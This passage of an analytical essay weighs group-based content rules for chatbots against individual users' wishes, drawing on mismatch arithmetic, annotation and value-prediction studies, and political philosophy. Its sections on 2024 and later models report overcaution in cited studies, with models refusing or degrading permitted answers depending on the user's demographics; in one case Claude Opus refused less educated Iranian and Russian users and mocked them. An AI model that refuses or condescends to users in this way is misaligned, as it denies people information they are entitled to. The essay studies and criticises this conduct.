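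The same arithmetic works for any number of groups. Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of all users and $p_g$ the share of the group that calls an item unsafe. The share of all users who call it unsafe is then $P = \sum_g w_g p_g$, and the better single rule mismatches $\min(P, 1-P)$ of them. Routing by each group's majority mismatches

$$M = \sum_g w_g \min(p_g,\, 1-p_g) \;\le\; \min(P,\, 1-P).$$

The inequality holds because $\min(p_g, 1-p_g)$ is never larger than $p_g$ or $1-p_g$, so the weighted sum can't be larger than $P$ or $1-P$. If assignment is perfect, routing never mismatches more people than a single rule does, but it helps only when the groups' majorities differ. In the DICES example, 61% of women and 55% of men called the conversation unsafe, so routing by gender would block it for both groups and leave the number of mismatched people unchanged.

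### When the system assigns people wrongly

Errors in assignment eat into this gain. Take two groups of equal size, with $p_1 < \tfrac12 < p_2$, and suppose the system puts a fraction $e$ of each group into the other. Everyone it misassigns gets the opposite rule. If the errors have nothing to do with people's views, the mismatch rises from $M$ to $M + e\,(p_2 - p_1)$. Perfect routing beats the better single rule by $\min(\tfrac12 - p_1,\; p_2 - \tfrac12)$, so the two break even at

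$$e^{*} = \frac{\min\left(\tfrac12 - p_1,\; p_2 - \tfrac12\right)}{p_2 - p_1}.$$

With the DICES percentages and equal groups, $e^{*}$ is 0.14/0.34, or about 41%, so even a fairly crude signal would make routing worthwhile by this count. The margin almost vanishes when one group is evenly split. In the Pew survey, 49% of South Africans and 80% of Kenyans called homosexuality morally unacceptable. If the two countries had equal numbers of users and everyone who disapproved wanted a chatbot to restrict the subject, which may not be true, perfect routing would beat restriction for everybody by one percentage point. An error rate above about 3% would cancel that gain.

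Real errors in assigning people to groups are related to those people's views. A migrant who has adopted the norms of her new country loses little when a location lookup treats her as a native. Someone who uses a VPN to get around local restrictions may be better off when the system gets her country wrong.

### What a count of mismatches leaves out

A count treats every mismatch as equally bad. In the DICES example, it gives the same weight to a Black rater being shown a joke about lynching and a White rater missing a pointless reply. Suppose that wrongly showing the reply is three times as harmful as wrongly blocking it. Routing then has a total harm of 9 × 3 + 7 = 34, compared with 23 for blocking the reply for everyone. In general, if $a$ is the harm of wrongly showing an item and $b$ the harm of wrongly blocking it, a system should block the item for a group when $p_g > b/(a+b)$. Here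 the threshold is 25%, so the system should block the reply for White raters too, since their figure is 36%. When a refusal does more harm than an unwelcome answer, as it might for someone looking for support, the threshold rises above one half.

It also matters whether the same people are mismatched each time. If a third of users are mismatched on each of 100 questions, everyone might get about 33 unsuitable answers, or a third of the users might never get a suitable one. The average is the same in both cases, but the second is much worse for a dissenting member.

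The formula's most serious omission is that people choose what to ask. It assumes that a random member of the group will ask any given question. Few of the 96% of Nigerians who call homosexuality morally unacceptable are likely to ask a chatbot where a gay person can find support. Many of those who do ask will come from the other 4%, or will have doubts about the majority view. A profile that matches the views of 96% of a population could therefore fail a large share of the people who ask the question.

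### Variation within countries

On questions where countries differ a great deal, routing by country can remove many mismatches. In Pew's figures for Sweden, Germany, the United States, South Africa, Kenya, Turkey and Nigeria, disapproval of homosexuality runs from 5% to 96%. If disapproval again stands for wanting a restriction and each country counts equally, the better single rule for all seven mismatches 49% of people, while routing by country mismatches 20%.

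Even in this sample, about 54% of the variance is between people in the same country. When a share $p$ of a population answers yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance of the answers is $p(1-p)$. This averages 0.134 across the seven countries, compared with 0.250 for all of them combined. The sample includes some of the most permissive and most disapproving countries in the survey, so the differences between countries look larger than they would in a more typical selection.

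The World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values, gives a broader picture. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, measured how divided its respondents are within a country using Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share who give answer $i$. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer, and it rises as answers spread out. A value of 1.0 corresponds to an even spread over about 2.7 answers. In the United States, nearly half of the survey's questions exceeded 1.0. The measure has limits, because it treats the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" like the gap between "agree" and "disagree", and questions with more options can reach higher values. But "the American view" is clearly a poor summary of the answers to many of these questions.

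Zhu and colleagues also trained a random forest model to predict people's answers, and ranked people's traits by how much each contributed to the predictions. Religion, income or occupation mattered considerably more than country for some values. On those subjects, looking up a person's location provides one of the less useful facts for predicting their answers.

### From the group to the person

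An ecological fallacy is an inference from how a group behaves on average to how one of its members behaves. Group averages can differ sharply and still predict little about an individual. In DICES, for example, the gap between Black and White raters was 34 percentage points, yet anyone who guessed each rater's judgment from race alone would have been wrong about a third of them.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether group traits help predict how individuals judge toxic comments. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans, about 22 from each. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each person, trained on that person's judgments. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, with groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The added layer could have improved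 the predictions just by making the model larger, so they built a third version with the same layers but with people randomly shuffled between groups.

Real groups did no better than shuffled ones. For women, the average score was 62.23 with the baseline, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63, respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant for any trait.

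This result only partly counts against group-level routing. A group label added nothing detectable once the model had a couple of dozen of a person's own judgments. A system has no such judgments for a new user, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group traits can still serve as a first guess. Relying on the group is much harder to justify once the system has learned how a particular user judges things. The researchers also used a small language model, and they tested each trait separately, so they could not tell whether a combination such as age and education would have helped.

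Later work suggests combinations of demographic traits do matter. Rastogi and colleagues divided agreement within a group by agreement between its members and outsiders, so a score of 1 means members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12. Every other group defined by a single trait scored between 0.97 and 1.06, and none of those scores was significant after correction for multiple tests. Some combinations of age and ethnicity scored much higher, reaching 1.38 for Black members of Generation Z and 1.29 for Black millennials. Homan and colleagues also found that race and gender interacted strongly, especially for South Asian and East Asian women.

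Narrower groups require more raters, however, and studies soon run out of them. Rastogi and colleagues' 630 people filled 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, or 21 people each. Zhu and colleagues described people by 11 traits, including country, religion, income and occupation. They wanted to train a model only on groups that agree, so they dropped answers wherever people with the same 11 traits disagreed on a question, which removed about 9.2% of the samples. But only about a third of the samples shared a combination of traits with any other, so most of those that remained counted as consensus only because there was no one else in the group to disagree.

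Even with all 11 traits, and with the known disagreements removed, the trained model chose the right answer only 48.6% of the time for combinations of traits it had not seen before. GPT-4o was right 48.5% of the time. This is better than guessing, since many questions had more than two options and the wrong answers were often close, such as "agree" for "strongly agree". Still, a system with far more information than a location lookup provides would be wrong about a person's exact answer roughly half the time.

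## What a group profile does to answers given to members who differ

Once a model has attached a group profile to a user, it may attribute the group's values to her, advise her to follow a norm she has said she doesn't share, or refuse to tell her something it would tell somebody else, as happened to the woman who asked about being gay. Researchers have measured the attribution of values fairly well and refusals much less well.

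### Group values in place of the user's own

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a profile helps a model represent a person or only her group. They had seven models answer 55 World Values Survey questions, five from each of 11 subject areas, for each of 1,000 anonymous respondents to the survey. In one condition, the models were given no information about the person. In another, they were given a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, they were given a conversation between a user and a chatbot in which those facts came up.

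Let $h_u$ be the list of answers that user $u$ gave, $m_u$ the model's answers for that user, and $c_g$ the centre of the user's group $g$, meaning the median answer its members gave to each question. With $N$ users, the two main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u r(m_u, h_u), \qquad \text{homogenization} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert m_u - c_g\rVert < \lVert h_u - c_g\rVert\big].$$

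Value alignment accuracy is the average correlation $r$ between the model's answers and the user's. The homogenization rate is the share of users for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's centre than the user's own answers are. Zhong and colleagues grouped people by one trait at a time and averaged the rate over the six traits. For a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with another group member's, which gave a rate of about 50%.

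Giving GPT-5.1 a profile raised its accuracy from 0.584 to 0.613, but for 80.8% of users, the model's answers were closer to the group's centre than the user's own answers were. In the table, accuracy with a dialogue is averaged over two sets of conversations, one about careers and one about investment.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue |
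|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

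The two smallest models don't fit the pattern, because a profile made both of them less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B's answers still moved towards the groups' centres. Llama-3.1-8B's answers stayed well away from them, but were inconsistent rather than better suited to individuals. It gave a middling answer about a 57-year-old Serbian clerk's confidence in elections when it had his profile. After a conversation about his career, it chose "a great deal". After one about investments, it chose the same option but explained that he had none at all. A low homogenization rate can therefore come from erratic answers as well as from answers that fit the person.

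### How much of the pull is sound prediction

Zhong and colleagues conclude that most models replace the individual with a demographic prototype, but the homogenization rate alone can't establish that. Anyone who knows only that a man is a 57-year-old Serbian clerk should guess near the middle of what such people say, because other guesses will usually be further off. A predictor that always gave the group's median would score close to 100% on homogenization and could still be about the best available. One that copied a random member of the group would match the 50% baseline, but its average squared error would be twice that of a predictor that gave the group's mean. The baseline describes how people vary, so a predictor shouldn't be expected to match it.

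The accuracy gains don't correspond well to homogenization. Llama-3.1-70B and QwQ-32B gained the most accuracy from a profile, but they had the lowest homogenization rates of the five models that gained. Llama-3.1-70B's rate of 55.3% is just above the 45% to 55% range that Zhong and colleagues give for the baseline.

To check whether the pull was towards the user's own group, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recomputed the rate after each shuffle. For the five models that gained from a profile, the rate with the true groups was higher than nearly all the shuffled rates on every trait. That shows a real effect of group, but not a large one. GPT-5.1's rate was on average 5.43 standard deviations above the shuffled rates. If those rates varied about as much as independent draws from 1,000 people, the standard deviation would be around 1.3 percentage points and the gap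 about seven points. By that rough estimate, most of the pull is towards a middle that many groups share.

Some of the models' behaviour looks like stereotyping. A model that simply predicted each group's typical answers would place the groups as far apart as they really are, but five of the seven models exaggerated the distance, QwQ-32B by 77% and Qwen2.5-72B by 46%. GPT-5.1, the strongest model in the study, understated it by about 5%, and its behaviour looks most like ordinary prediction.

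Even a sound prediction from a group profile can be far off for a dissenting member. Suppose the median answer in her group is 2 on a ten-point scale, her neighbour's answer is 3 and hers is 9. A guess of 2 is wrong by one point for the neighbour and by seven for her. Predictions could therefore improve by 0.029 on average and still get worse for the people furthest from the centre. A forecaster with no other information has to accept this, but a chatbot can ask her for her own view.

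The study measures how well models predict a user's views by having them fill in a questionnaire on the user's behalf. It does not show that a profile leads to refusals. A model that wrongly predicts that the woman disapproves of homosexuality might still tell her where to find support. Testing whether such predictions change what a model will discuss requires a different experiment.

### A conversation in place of a profile

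Homogenization fell for all seven models when a conversation replaced the profile. But GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and the two smallest models were less accurate with a conversation than with no information about the user. Their answers moved away from the group's centre but got no closer to the person. Zhong and colleagues interpret the fall in homogenization as a sign that conversations preserve individuality better than labels do, but the lower accuracy suggests otherwise.

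The way the researchers made the conversations probably explains this. GPT-5 played the user, working from the same list of traits. The Serbian clerk asks which short course would raise his pay fastest, and nothing he says reveals how his values differ from those of other Serbian clerks. Such details can change a model's answers without making them more accurate about him. The researchers also gave the model different instructions, to adopt the user's perspective in the dialogue prompt and to tailor its answer to the user's situation in the profile prompt.

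The length of the conversation mattered for some models. In career conversations, GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five. Qwen2.5-72B's was still 72.9% after five. Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. For three of the four models they tested, the answers were again further from the group's centre than when the models were given a profile. But that test measured only distance from the centre, not agreement with the person speaking.

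A dissenting member would want a model to use what she says about her own values. In the closest thing to a test of this, GPT-5.1's homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3% when it received short statements drawn from the user's survey answers alongside the profile, for example that the user was sceptical of government. Zhong and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and statements as broad as "this user strongly values family" would fit most members of many groups, so they may have contained little information about how the user differs.

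### A stated preference against a cultural norm

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) told models what a person preferred and asked whether that should outweigh the local norm. Their test, PACT, has 318,720 items based on two collections of customs from around the world. Each item has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country sets the norm. GPT-4o wrote a plausible preference that conflicts with the norm. In one item, a woman visiting a home in Afghanistan is about to go out with the family. She can cover her hair with a hijab or leave it uncovered, with a loose scarf around her neck. The model has to choose between following the culture and allowing the preference.

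Borah and colleagues found that country context shifted these choices by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for age and 0.7 for gender. Models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings and followed the norm more often in most of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Llama-3.1-8B allowed them most in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Part of the country effect may come from differences in the norms themselves, because tipping in an American restaurant and covering one's hair in Afghanistan are not equally easy to refuse.

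A comparison between insiders and visitors avoids this problem because it varies the actor's country while keeping the situation the same. Models allowed the preference least often when the actor and receiver came from the same country, and more often when the actor was a foreigner. So a dissenting member gets less leeway than a visitor who wants the same thing. This is reasonable for table manners, where hosts forgive a guest who doesn't know the custom. It would be much harder to defend for safety norms, because a tourist could then ask about being gay more freely than a citizen.

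The choice of model mattered even more than the country. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed preferences most often, while Qwen and DeepSeek models mostly followed the norm. Mistral-7B almost always followed it, even in items where the receiver also preferred to ignore it. Training models to follow instructions made Llama more likely to allow preferences, but made Mistral and DeepSeek less likely to. Developers may therefore be setting the balance between a group's norms and a member's wishes without having decided what it should be.

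Models also gave way more readily to preferences about identity, style, health or safety than to those about habit or convenience. They may therefore be more likely to accommodate a user who says that a norm offends her sense of who she is than one who just doesn't follow it.

The test allows only two answers, so it leaves out much of what good advice would contain. For example, the visitor in Afghanistan might want to know what could happen to her if she goes out with her hair uncovered. Except for GPT-5.4-mini, the models in the main experiment are small, although Borah and colleagues found the same general pattern in larger ones.

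### People's disagreement about their own culture

Borah and colleagues also presented 63 scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked what each person would do and what would be socially appropriate. People agreed least when the scenario was set in their own country. This fits earlier findings in psychology that people see more variety in their own group than in others. So a profile written by outsiders may make a norm look more settled than it seems to those who live with it.

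Small samples inflate the measure of agreement, which is the share of people who chose the more common option. SPICA's two guaranteed ratings per group could hide dissent in a similar way. The 4,098 judgments average about 33 for each question about each scenario, spread over participants from five countries. If the comparisons about foreign countries drew on fewer people, they would show more agreement for that reason alone.

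What people would do also differed from what they considered appropriate. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow a personal preference than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans were less willing. A model that learns what people consider appropriate would therefore misstate what many of them want, and the direction of the error would vary by country.

Models captured little of this disagreement. GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority's choice most often, but the correlation between its uncertainty and people's was only 0.24, and the correlation was lower for every other model. GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B were the most permissive models in the main test, but both chose the cultural norm more often than people did. Adding a participant's country and other traits to the prompt didn't reliably help. The average error in matching how often people allowed a preference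 fell from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen but rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek.

### Refusals and worse answers in the models of 2024

Most direct evidence that a model refuses more often because of who is asking comes from models that companies have since replaced. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each preceded by a short introduction from an imaginary user. When the user declared conservative views, the model refused 44% of requests for right-leaning arguments and 68% of requests for left-leaning ones. For users who declared liberal views, it refused 76% of requests for right-leaning arguments and 40% for left-leaning ones.

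The model also seemed to infer politics from other traits. To measure this, Li and colleagues compared each imaginary user's pattern of refusals with the patterns for declared conservatives and declared liberals. If $r_q$ is the list of user $q$'s refusal rates over all requests, and $\bar r_C$ and $\bar r_L$ are the average lists for the conservatives and liberals, a group's score is the average over its members of

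$$\rho(r_q, \bar r_C) - \rho(r_q, \bar r_L),$$

where $\rho$ is a correlation. The model treated older, male and White users more like conservatives, and younger, female and Black users more like liberals. Even football mattered: the more Republican a team's real supporters were, the more the model treated an imaginary supporter as a conservative ($\rho = 0.42$).

These guesses matched real voting patterns, so they misjudge people who dissent from their group. Women in the experiment got more refusals than men when they asked for right-leaning arguments. A conservative woman who hadn't mentioned her politics would have faced more refusals because of the model's assumption about women, though the researchers didn't test such combinations. Their figures also overstate how often ordinary users met refusals, because they kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others.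 GPT-3.5 wrote the introductions, so they reflect how it portrays each group.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B were all less accurate on the misconception questions for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from users with both traits, compared with 3.61% when it had no biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than usual.

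Among Claude's refusals to less educated users, 43.74% contained condescending, patronizing or mocking language. In one, Claude told the user that the question seemed outside "your life experiences in your small village". Claude also refused to answer questions about nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, drugs and other subjects for less educated users from Iran and Russia, though it answered the same questions for other people. An Iranian woman could therefore have been refused information about her own body, though she hadn't asked for this restriction and no law required it. The biographies were close to caricature, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves this way. But a memory feature can supply the same facts without the user repeating them.

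A model can also infer a user's politics from a few opinions and carry that inference into later conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) told ChatGPT (GPT-4o) what imaginary users thought about guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, but never named a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers for the user with typically Republican opinions mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers for the other user mentioned "democracy" and "global" concerns more often. The difference appeared whether the opinions were in the user's custom instructions or in ChatGPT's memory.

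The study is small and qualitative, and both imaginary users followed a party line on all four issues. Someone who opposes abortion but wants strict climate policy would be a better test. A model given only her view on abortion might frame climate questions around the economy because her supposed allies care about it, and she might never learn that the model had selected arguments to appeal to her.

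### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated either of the 2024 refusal experiments on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) is the nearest, but it used two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models had to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began by stating that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man, while others used African American English or Singaporean English without stating an identity.

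Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White. When the instruction was in African American English, the difference almost disappeared. Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity sets off safety filters that a dialect does not. But only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and users who said they were White received the most of these, 15. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Since the prompts ended in sentence fragments, many of these may have been misunderstandings. Even so, Gemma failed more often for some users than for others, which is unfair to them whatever the cause.

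Other recent work assigns the identity to the model instead of the user. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models personas such as a Black person or a Muslim and had them do harmless classification tasks. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama2-13B refused 87.36% of the time and the newer Llama3.2-3B 0.10%. Newer Qwen models also refused less, but Gemma's refusal rate rose from 0.19% for the first 7B model to 13.18% for Gemma2-9B. In newer models, the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated the effect of personas.

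Averages across models can still hide a large difference in one of them. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey about abortion stigma as various personas. Llama-3.1-8B refused at least once in three attempts for 75.0% of personas whose race was "Other" and for 8.1% of White ones. No other model in the study refused. As in the 2024 results for Claude Opus, the unequal treatment was severe but limited to one model, so a user's experience may depend heavily on which model she uses.

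Refusals of ordinary medical questions have become rare. In *HealMed* (2026), a test across nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended questions and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall and 2.00% in Zulu. The questions varied by language, not by who was asking, and came from medical benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about contested subjects such as homosexuality. The low rates do suggest that a study counting only refusals could miss most of the unequal treatment in current models.

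Differences in quality have lasted longer. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, rewrote real requests for help with writing at different levels of English and compared the responses of 34 open models. The least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. The models mirrored the user's vocabulary and way of organizing a text, but not spelling mistakes. These results partly support the 2024 finding about non-native speakers, but the prompts contained no biography. A user can therefore get a weaker answer because of how she writes, even if the model has no profile of her group, and correcting her assigned group would not improve that answer.

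## Arguments for following the group's norms and for following the individual

Any group profile will misdescribe some of the people it covers, however carefully a developer builds it. That doesn't settle whether systems should use profiles, because laws, schools and hospitals also apply general rules to people who don't fit them. Whether the woman who asked about being gay has a valid complaint depends on why a system should follow her group's norms and on what she is owed as an individual.

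### Communities that govern themselves

One argument for following the group's norms is that communities are entitled to run their own affairs. On this view, what a widely used chatbot will discuss is one of those affairs, much like the school curriculum, so a foreign company should follow the community's norms instead of its own.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, supports the premise with cases in which a majority can overpower a minority without violating anyone's individual rights. For example, a state can encourage settlers to move into a minority's homeland until they outnumber it, and the human right to move freely within a country helps the settlers. Kymlicka also explains why many American Indians don't want the US Supreme Court to review their tribes' internal decisions. Many of their leaders endorse the rights in the American constitution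 but object to the court, which has had no Indian members and upheld the seizure of their land. Kenyans could make a similar complaint about a Californian company that decides what they may read, even if its principles are good.

But somebody has to state what the community's norm is. Kymlicka warns that leaders who claim their people are united against an alien idea may be protecting themselves from critics inside the group. *Multiculturalism as Fairness* (Kukathas, 1997), a long review of Kymlicka's theory, gives an example from South Australia. Some Ngarrindjeri women disputed politically sensitive claims about their people's culture, and the Aboriginal political elite and its supporters opposed them. A company that had asked for "the Ngarrindjeri view" would probably have heard from the women's opponents.

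A defender of self-government can reply that some communities have fair ways to decide who speaks for them. Kymlicka distinguishes tribes whose constitutions and courts check arbitrary use of power from groups without such institutions. By this standard, a rule from an accountable legislature deserves much more deference than the rules GPT-5 wrote for Nigeria.

Even a legitimate community doesn't need to decide everything together. Its members need a common decision about which language a school teaches in or which days public offices close, but not about what a chatbot tells one woman in private. In *Multiculturalism and liberal democracy*, an interview with Filimon Peonidis, Kymlicka makes a similar point about religious courts. He says people have a right to consult their religious authorities about marriage and divorce, but those authorities have no inherent right to have the state enforce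 their judgments. Similarly, a believer may ask a chatbot to answer as her church would, but the church has no claim to have its teaching applied to a member who doesn't want it. A company isn't a state and may choose to help the church, but the community's right to self-government doesn't oblige it to.

### Local knowledge of harm

Another argument for following the group's norms is that the danger of an answer depends on local facts, which local people know better than a distant developer. People in the woman's country may know whether the police search phones, which clinics inform a patient's family, and whether an online "support group" is a trap.

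This knowledge causes trouble when other people use it to decide for her. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that when society overrules someone's judgment about her own life, it relies on general presumptions. These may be false, and even true ones are easily misapplied by people who see her case only from outside. Although the majority in her country is local, it probably knows less about what happens to gay people there than they do themselves.

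Local people also have less authority to decide what counts as a harm than to judge what causes one. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, recount a dispute about smallpox vaccination in India. Once the disease was under control, a goddess people had worshipped for protection against it lost her purpose. Critics of the campaign called it typically Western to think health is always better than sickness. Baccarini and Perhat agree with the philosopher Brian Barry, who replied that people everywhere have recognised pain, hunger, captivity and humiliation as harms.

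A chatbot can respect both Mill's argument and local knowledge by telling the woman what local people know and then answering her. For example, if the police in her country read people's messages, the chatbot can warn her before telling her where to find support. Kymlicka argues similarly in the interview that if families force some girls to wear headscarves, the state should stop the coercion instead of banning headscarves for everyone.

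This argument applies to private conversations better than the argument from self-government does, because the danger is to the user herself. A conversation also stops being private when somebody takes her phone.

### The need for a default

A model has to answer a new user's first message before it knows much about her, and most users never change a default. A default that follows her country's norm is more likely to suit her than one that follows the developer's.

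Kymlicka argues similarly that states can't be culturally neutral, because they have to use some language and choose some public holidays. Kukathas agrees that one culture will dominate, but he thinks a hands-off policy is still coherent, because a government can see that the result will favour some groups and decline to correct it. He also fears that officials who intervene will push people into categories that are easy to count and manage. A developer could likewise keep one default worldwide and accept that it suits some people better than others. That policy would be coherent but not neutral, because the developer chose the rules and the training data.

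Few people change defaults, which is also a reason for caution. A default that nobody changes effectively decides the matter for dissenting members. Many of them don't know it exists, so their silence isn't good evidence that they agree. A developer can tell users about the default and consider how harmful each kind of mistake is, as well as how common. Someone who gets an unwanted answer about homosexuality can stop reading, while someone who gets a refusal may not know what she has missed. For instructions that could injure somebody, a mistaken answer is worse than a mistaken refusal.

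This argument applies to every private conversation, because each one needs a first answer, but only until the user says what she wants. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that her own judgments can then replace the group's.

### Norms that work only if others follow them

Some norms benefit people only if most of them comply. Suppose that each of $n$ members who follows a norm gives up $c$ and produces a benefit $b$ for every member, including herself. When

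$$b < c < nb,$$

everyone is better off if all of them follow the norm than if none do, yet each does better still by breaking it alone. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a class of 30 pupils, let $b = 1$ and $c = 5$, where the norm is to write one's own essays. If all 30 comply, each gains 25. A pupil who secretly uses a chatbot gains 29, and if everyone does the same, they all gain nothing.

Kukathas compares internal restrictions to norms of this kind. A small group may restrict its members because if some defect, the rest may follow until the group dissolves into the wider society.

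The essay norm still makes sense when the conversation is private, because the pupil hands in the result and other pupils' marks suffer. The woman's question produces nothing that affects others in this way. Her neighbours can follow their own norm just as well after she reads the answer, unless the thought of her reading it bothers them. If that discomfort counted as a loss, a majority could forbid anything a member did alone.

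Many such conversations together can gradually change what people believe, and a defender of the group could say that the loss comes from this combined effect. But a tradition that would collapse as soon as its members could ask about alternatives depends on their not asking. Kymlicka argues that human rights leave group life possible and only ensure that people maintain their traditions voluntarily, without forcible suppression of dissent.

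### Autonomy

The case for following the individual usually starts with autonomy, a person's capacity to direct her own life. Mill argued that customs suit customary circumstances and characters, and that a particular person's may be unusual. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of her own life. He held that she needs certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

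A refusal reduces the options the woman knows about. A system that trims an answer without telling her may also weaken her independence, because she can't allow for an omission she doesn't know about. In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, Moreau argues that people sometimes have a right to decide how to live without having to treat traits such as race or sex as drawbacks, and that denying them this freedom fails to treat them as equals. If the woman has to consider how her nationality will affect the answer whenever she asks a question, she has lost some of that freedom.

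However, many communities don't value autonomy highly, and a principle requiring them to may just be another foreign norm. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) describes the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh's view that a community deserves to be left alone if it respects human dignity, protects basic interests, doesn't threaten outsiders and keeps the allegiance of most of its members. Kukathas adds that people do many of the things they cherish on a whim or by accident, without much deliberation.

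The woman can accept all of this. She isn't asking her neighbours to value autonomy or change their own answers. Parekh's test also depends on the allegiance of most members, which leaves open what the community owes the others. Baccarini and Perhat argue from freedom of conscience, which a community's conservative members also want for themselves, and so avoid relying on the value of autonomy.

The argument from autonomy is strongest in a private conversation, where an answer affects the fewest other people, and weaker when a user wants help with something that would hurt somebody else. Mill also limited his principle to adults, so a thirteen-year-old who objects to his school's chatbot can't rely on it to the same extent.

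### The claim to be treated as an individual

An employer may reject a young woman because women leave jobs to raise children more often than men do, even though she has never considered leaving. *Differences That Make a Difference*, a chapter on computer profiling, quotes such an applicant as objecting, "Don't judge me by my group!" But the chapter also describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking. A ban on all inferences from group membership would stop a doctor from considering a patient's age.

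According to the definition in Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's "We Are All Different" (2011), we treat a person as an individual if we use all the relevant information about her that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. A chatbot that knows only a user's country may therefore rely on that. It fails to treat her as an individual if it ignores what she has told it, and perhaps also if it doesn't ask when asking would take almost no effort. Without the word "reasonably", the definition would encourage companies to collect as much as they could about everybody.

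Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also permits generalization but ties the requirement to treat people as individuals to autonomy. A decision-maker should give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, and shouldn't predict her choices in a way that belittles her capacity to make them. In a later article, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he describes this as taking due account of what her self-defining choices convey. He also argues there that even inferences from race need not be disrespectful, and that respect can sometimes require them.

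The two accounts can have different implications for a chatbot. Suppose a developer finds that a user's country predicts her ratings of the chatbot's answers better than her stated preference does. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, the system only has to use both facts, so her country could outweigh what she said. Under Eidelson's, the weight of her statement doesn't seem to depend only on how well it predicts her ratings, because stating what she wants is one of the ways she shapes her life.

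A sceptic might call the requirement empty, because all knowledge of individuals involves generalization. Even when we take the woman at her word, we rely on the generalization that people usually mean what they say. This objection would defeat a rule that allowed only "individual" evidence, but it is weaker against Eidelson's account, which concerns whether the evidence reflects a person's own choices.

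Philosophers developed these accounts largely for cases such as hiring, where someone must predict what a person will do. A chatbot doesn't have to predict whether the woman wants to discuss homosexuality, because she has just asked about it. Her question is better evidence of what she wants than any survey of her country. Statistics are still useful when a chatbot must judge a risk it can't easily ask about, such as whether the user is a child, and neither account forbids that use.

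### People with more than one affiliation

In *Identity and Violence* (2006), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the habit of classifying people by a single affiliation, usually religion or civilization. A person also has a nationality, a profession, political opinions, a gender and tastes in music, and has to decide how much each matters in a given situation. Sen accepted that circumstances limit this choice. He objected when governments dealt with citizens of immigrant descent mainly through religious leaders, because this treated religion as the only affiliation that mattered.

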